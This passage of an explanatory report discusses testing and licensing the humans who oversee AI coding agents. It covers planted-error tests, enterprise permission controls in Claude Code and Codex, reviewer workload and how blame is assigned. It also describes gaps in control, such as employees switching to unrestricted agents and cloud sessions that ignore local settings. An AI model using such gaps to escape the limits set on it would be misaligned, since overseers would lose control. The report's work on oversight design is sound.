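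The most concrete official advice is in the *Human oversight guideline* (2025) from Spain's AI agency, AESIA. It recommends assessing people after their training and giving high-risk systems a "forced error" mode, which produces deliberate mistakes so the employer can see who catches them. In one example, an insulin pump proposes an unsuitable dose, which the doctor must notice and correct. The guide is not binding and sets no pass mark for this kind of planted-error test.

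AESIA wants forced errors to appear only in test environments, because an error planted in real work could cause harm. TechDispatch recommends simulated anomalies during ordinary work and cites the fake threats used in baggage screening as a model. The shop could follow both recommendations if the software blocked a planted migration from running even when the overseer approved it.

More detailed standards are being developed. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), a draft European standard on human oversight that was open for comment until October, has clauses on testing for automation bias and on training material. Its only clause headed "competency requirements" concerns people who review remote biometric identifications. The Commission also planned guidelines on deployers' obligations for 2026, according to EOC's *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*.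 TechDispatch calls for standard measures of how well human oversight performs, which employers would need to compare overseers.

### How drone pilots qualify

The EU's drone rules are much more specific. The training and tests a pilot needs depend on the kind of flight, mainly on how much danger it poses to people on the ground.

| Kind of flight | What the pilot must do |
|---|---|
| A drone under 250 grams | Read the manufacturer's instructions |
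| Most heavier drones, flown well away from people | Take an online course and pass a 40-question test |
| Certain drones of up to 4 kg, flown nearer to people | Also practise flying, and pass a further 30-question exam |
| Some standard riskier flights, such as beyond the pilot's sight | Pass another theory exam and a practical assessment |

These rules combine two of the positions on AI agents. The risk of the flight determines which test a person must pass before flying. At the shop, similar rules would let anyone have an agent reformat code, but only someone who had passed a practical test could approve a column deletion. Regulators also avoid testing everybody on everything, which would be unworkable for people overseeing agents.

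Hobbyists have to follow the drone rules too, since a falling drone can injure a stranger whether or not the pilot is at work. The AI Act's exemption for personal use is harder to defend when a hobbyist's agent can send messages or change other people's files. However, drone exams are easier to write than exams for overseers, because the dangers of flying near a crowd change slowly. A pilot's certificate lasts five years, and in that time an agent's overseer would have worked with many different models.

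### What employers can already enforce

Employers can already limit what their staff allow an agent to do, without a new law. As Anthropic's *Managed settings* explains, a company's administrators can impose rules on Claude Code that individual developers can't override. They can turn off bypass mode and auto mode, and make the program ignore permission rules that developers have written for themselves. Administrators of OpenAI's Codex can similarly limit which approval policies staff may choose, and require a prompt before the agent opens a command shell.

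These limits can differ between groups of employees. Anthropic's two pages contradict each other on whether the settings it delivers from its own servers can vary by group, but a company can put a different settings file on each group's computers. Vaughan (2026), in *Codex Enterprise Admin Guide*, suggests one set of permissions for engineers, tighter limits for finance and legal staff, and full access for the people who run the company's systems. Because this sorts people by department, a new programmer on the database team would, from the first day, have the same permissions as the specialist.

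None of these products seems to set permissions by measured oversight skill. Most of the software needed to do so exists, but employers still lack a trustworthy score to put into it. Claude Code can run a "policy helper", a program supplied by the employer that works out the permissions each time Claude Code starts. An employer could write one that looks up the user's latest test result and blocks migrations if the result is too low or too old. Anthropic's *Server-managed settings* says that running sessions check for changes every hour when settings are delivered from Anthropic's servers, so a demotion could take effect within about an hour.

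### Verified identity and oversight skill

AI companies already give some users more freedom than others. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, which began in February 2026, lets people who have verified their identity use OpenAI's models for security work that safeguards might otherwise restrict. Businesses can request access for a whole team. Anthropic also has a verification programme for security professionals. The same request can come from a defender looking for a weakness to repair or a criminal looking for one to exploit, and these companies want to help only the defender.

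Such checks address misuse rather than the honest mistakes that a test of oversight skill is meant to address. The shop's new programmer has a real passport and good intentions, but would still approve the script that deletes the phone numbers. A skilled criminal, meanwhile, might catch every planted error in a skill test. Team-wide access would treat the new programmer and the specialist alike, despite their difference in skill.

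Identity checks could still support a licence for overseers. They would make it harder to send a more skilled friend to take the test, and they show that a maker can attach extra permissions to one person's account.

### Recording people's mistakes

A planted-error test records what each employee missed. Managers might use that record to decide pay or redundancies, even if they introduced the test only to set an agent's permissions. This could also damage oversight. TechDispatch argues that overseers can act freely only if they don't fear consequences for overriding the system, and someone who fears for their job after each miss may start refusing everything.

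The shop could show managers only a person's current level and its expiry date, and give the detailed results to the overseer and a trainer. It would have to keep those results for a while, because it needs earlier scores to detect a decline and earlier attempts to spot someone who passed by luck. The best protection is probably a written agreement, made before testing starts, not to use the results in appraisals. The AI Act expressly allows countries and collective agreements to give workers more protection.

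If the employer has an AI system rate its overseers, that system may count as high-risk. Data Protection Report gives performance management as an example of a high-risk purpose for an agent. If the system is high-risk, Article 26 would require the employer to tell workers and their representatives before using it, and generally to keep its logs for at least six months. A simple program that compares answers with a key is less likely to count as high-risk.

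### Novices and people with disabilities

A strict licence could keep novices from the work they need to do in order to learn. Letting them practise on a copy of the database, as suggested earlier, would reduce that problem. If freelancers have to pay for their own tests, the licence will also favour people with money or a generous employer, so whoever requires the test should pay for it.

Timed tests may also fail people for reasons unrelated to their judgment. An overseer who uses a screen reader might need five minutes for a script that others read in one. They should take the test with the tools they use at work, and have extra time unless the job itself requires a fast reaction, such as stopping an agent before it does damage.

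More prompts are not necessarily safer for this person, either. Suppose this person is as accurate as the specialist but takes five times as long over every check. With the earlier figures, the total for approving each action rises from 3.25 minutes to 7.25, while the total for monitoring the agent and reversing harm rises only from 3.2 to 4. If they can undo the agent's mistakes in time, they should have a more autonomous agent, and a rule that gave slower readers a less autonomous one would do the opposite.

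### The load on senior reviewers

If novices can't approve an agent's actions, a specialist has to. Ten novices with 40 prompts each would send the specialist 400 prompts a day. At one minute per prompt, reviewing them would take six hours and forty minutes. The specialist would have little time for anything else and would probably stop reading carefully well before the end. The rule that Amazon reportedly adopted, though it denied doing so, could put the same load on senior engineers.

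The shop should therefore send the specialist only the actions that nobody can easily undo. If those are one prompt in twenty, reviewing them takes 20 minutes a day. The specialist's manager would also have to treat the reviews as part of the job, since people who do them on top of a full workload have a reason to hurry.

Requiring a second signature means more work for reviewers. TechDispatch distinguishes sequential review, in which the second person sees the first person's decision, from parallel review, in which both judge independently. Parallel review prevents the first decision from influencing the second, but it takes two people's time on every action, so the shop could reserve it for deletions from the live database.

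### Moving to unrestricted tools

An employee who finds the company's agent too restrictive can use another one. The new programmer might paste the database structure into a personal account at home and bring back a script, which would leave the shop with less oversight than before. Gaps in the official tools make this easier. For example, cloud sessions hosted by Anthropic don't read the settings file on an employee's computer, so an administrator who relied only on that file would not control those sessions.

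Limits on the database work better than limits on one agent. If the programmer's account can't delete columns, a script that tries to delete them will fail whichever agent wrote it. The shop could keep the more powerful password in a separate system that runs a migration only after a licensed overseer approves it. That would also stop people from running a forbidden script by hand.

This doesn't help a freelancer who owns the database, or someone whose agent works on their own laptop. Nobody could enforce a licence in these cases without intrusive checks, and some people would run an openly available model with no restrictions. Enforcement would hardly be worth attempting for work that can harm only its owner. When the work can harm others, the company or service that holds the data is better placed to set limits than the maker of any one agent.

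### Blame for a licensed overseer

Licensing overseers makes it easier for an employer or an agent's maker to blame them when the agent fails, because the company could cite the test they passed as evidence that they should have caught the mistake. TechDispatch cites Madeleine Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for a human operator who absorbs the blame for a system's failure, much as the front of a car absorbs a crash.

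A pass mark below 100% means the company has accepted some misses. If the shop runs 250 migrations a year and 1% are bad, a specialist who stops 80% of the bad ones will miss about one every two years. That specialist is still performing at the licensed level, so the employer should bear the loss from these misses, or recover it from the maker if the agent was faulty. The overseer should answer for things within their control, such as approving scripts without opening them or letting someone else take the test.

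TechDispatch recommends that investigators look for causes beyond the overseer, such as too many alerts or procedures that left no time to act. They should also ask whether the overseer was really free to refuse. TechDispatch describes experiments with 1,400 professionals who made hiring and lending decisions, some with an AI system's recommendations. The professionals were no more likely to follow fair recommendations than unfair ones, and they tended to put their employer's interests ahead of fairness. A planted-error test taken in private wouldn't show whether the specialist would refuse a migration when the manager wanted it finished by noon.
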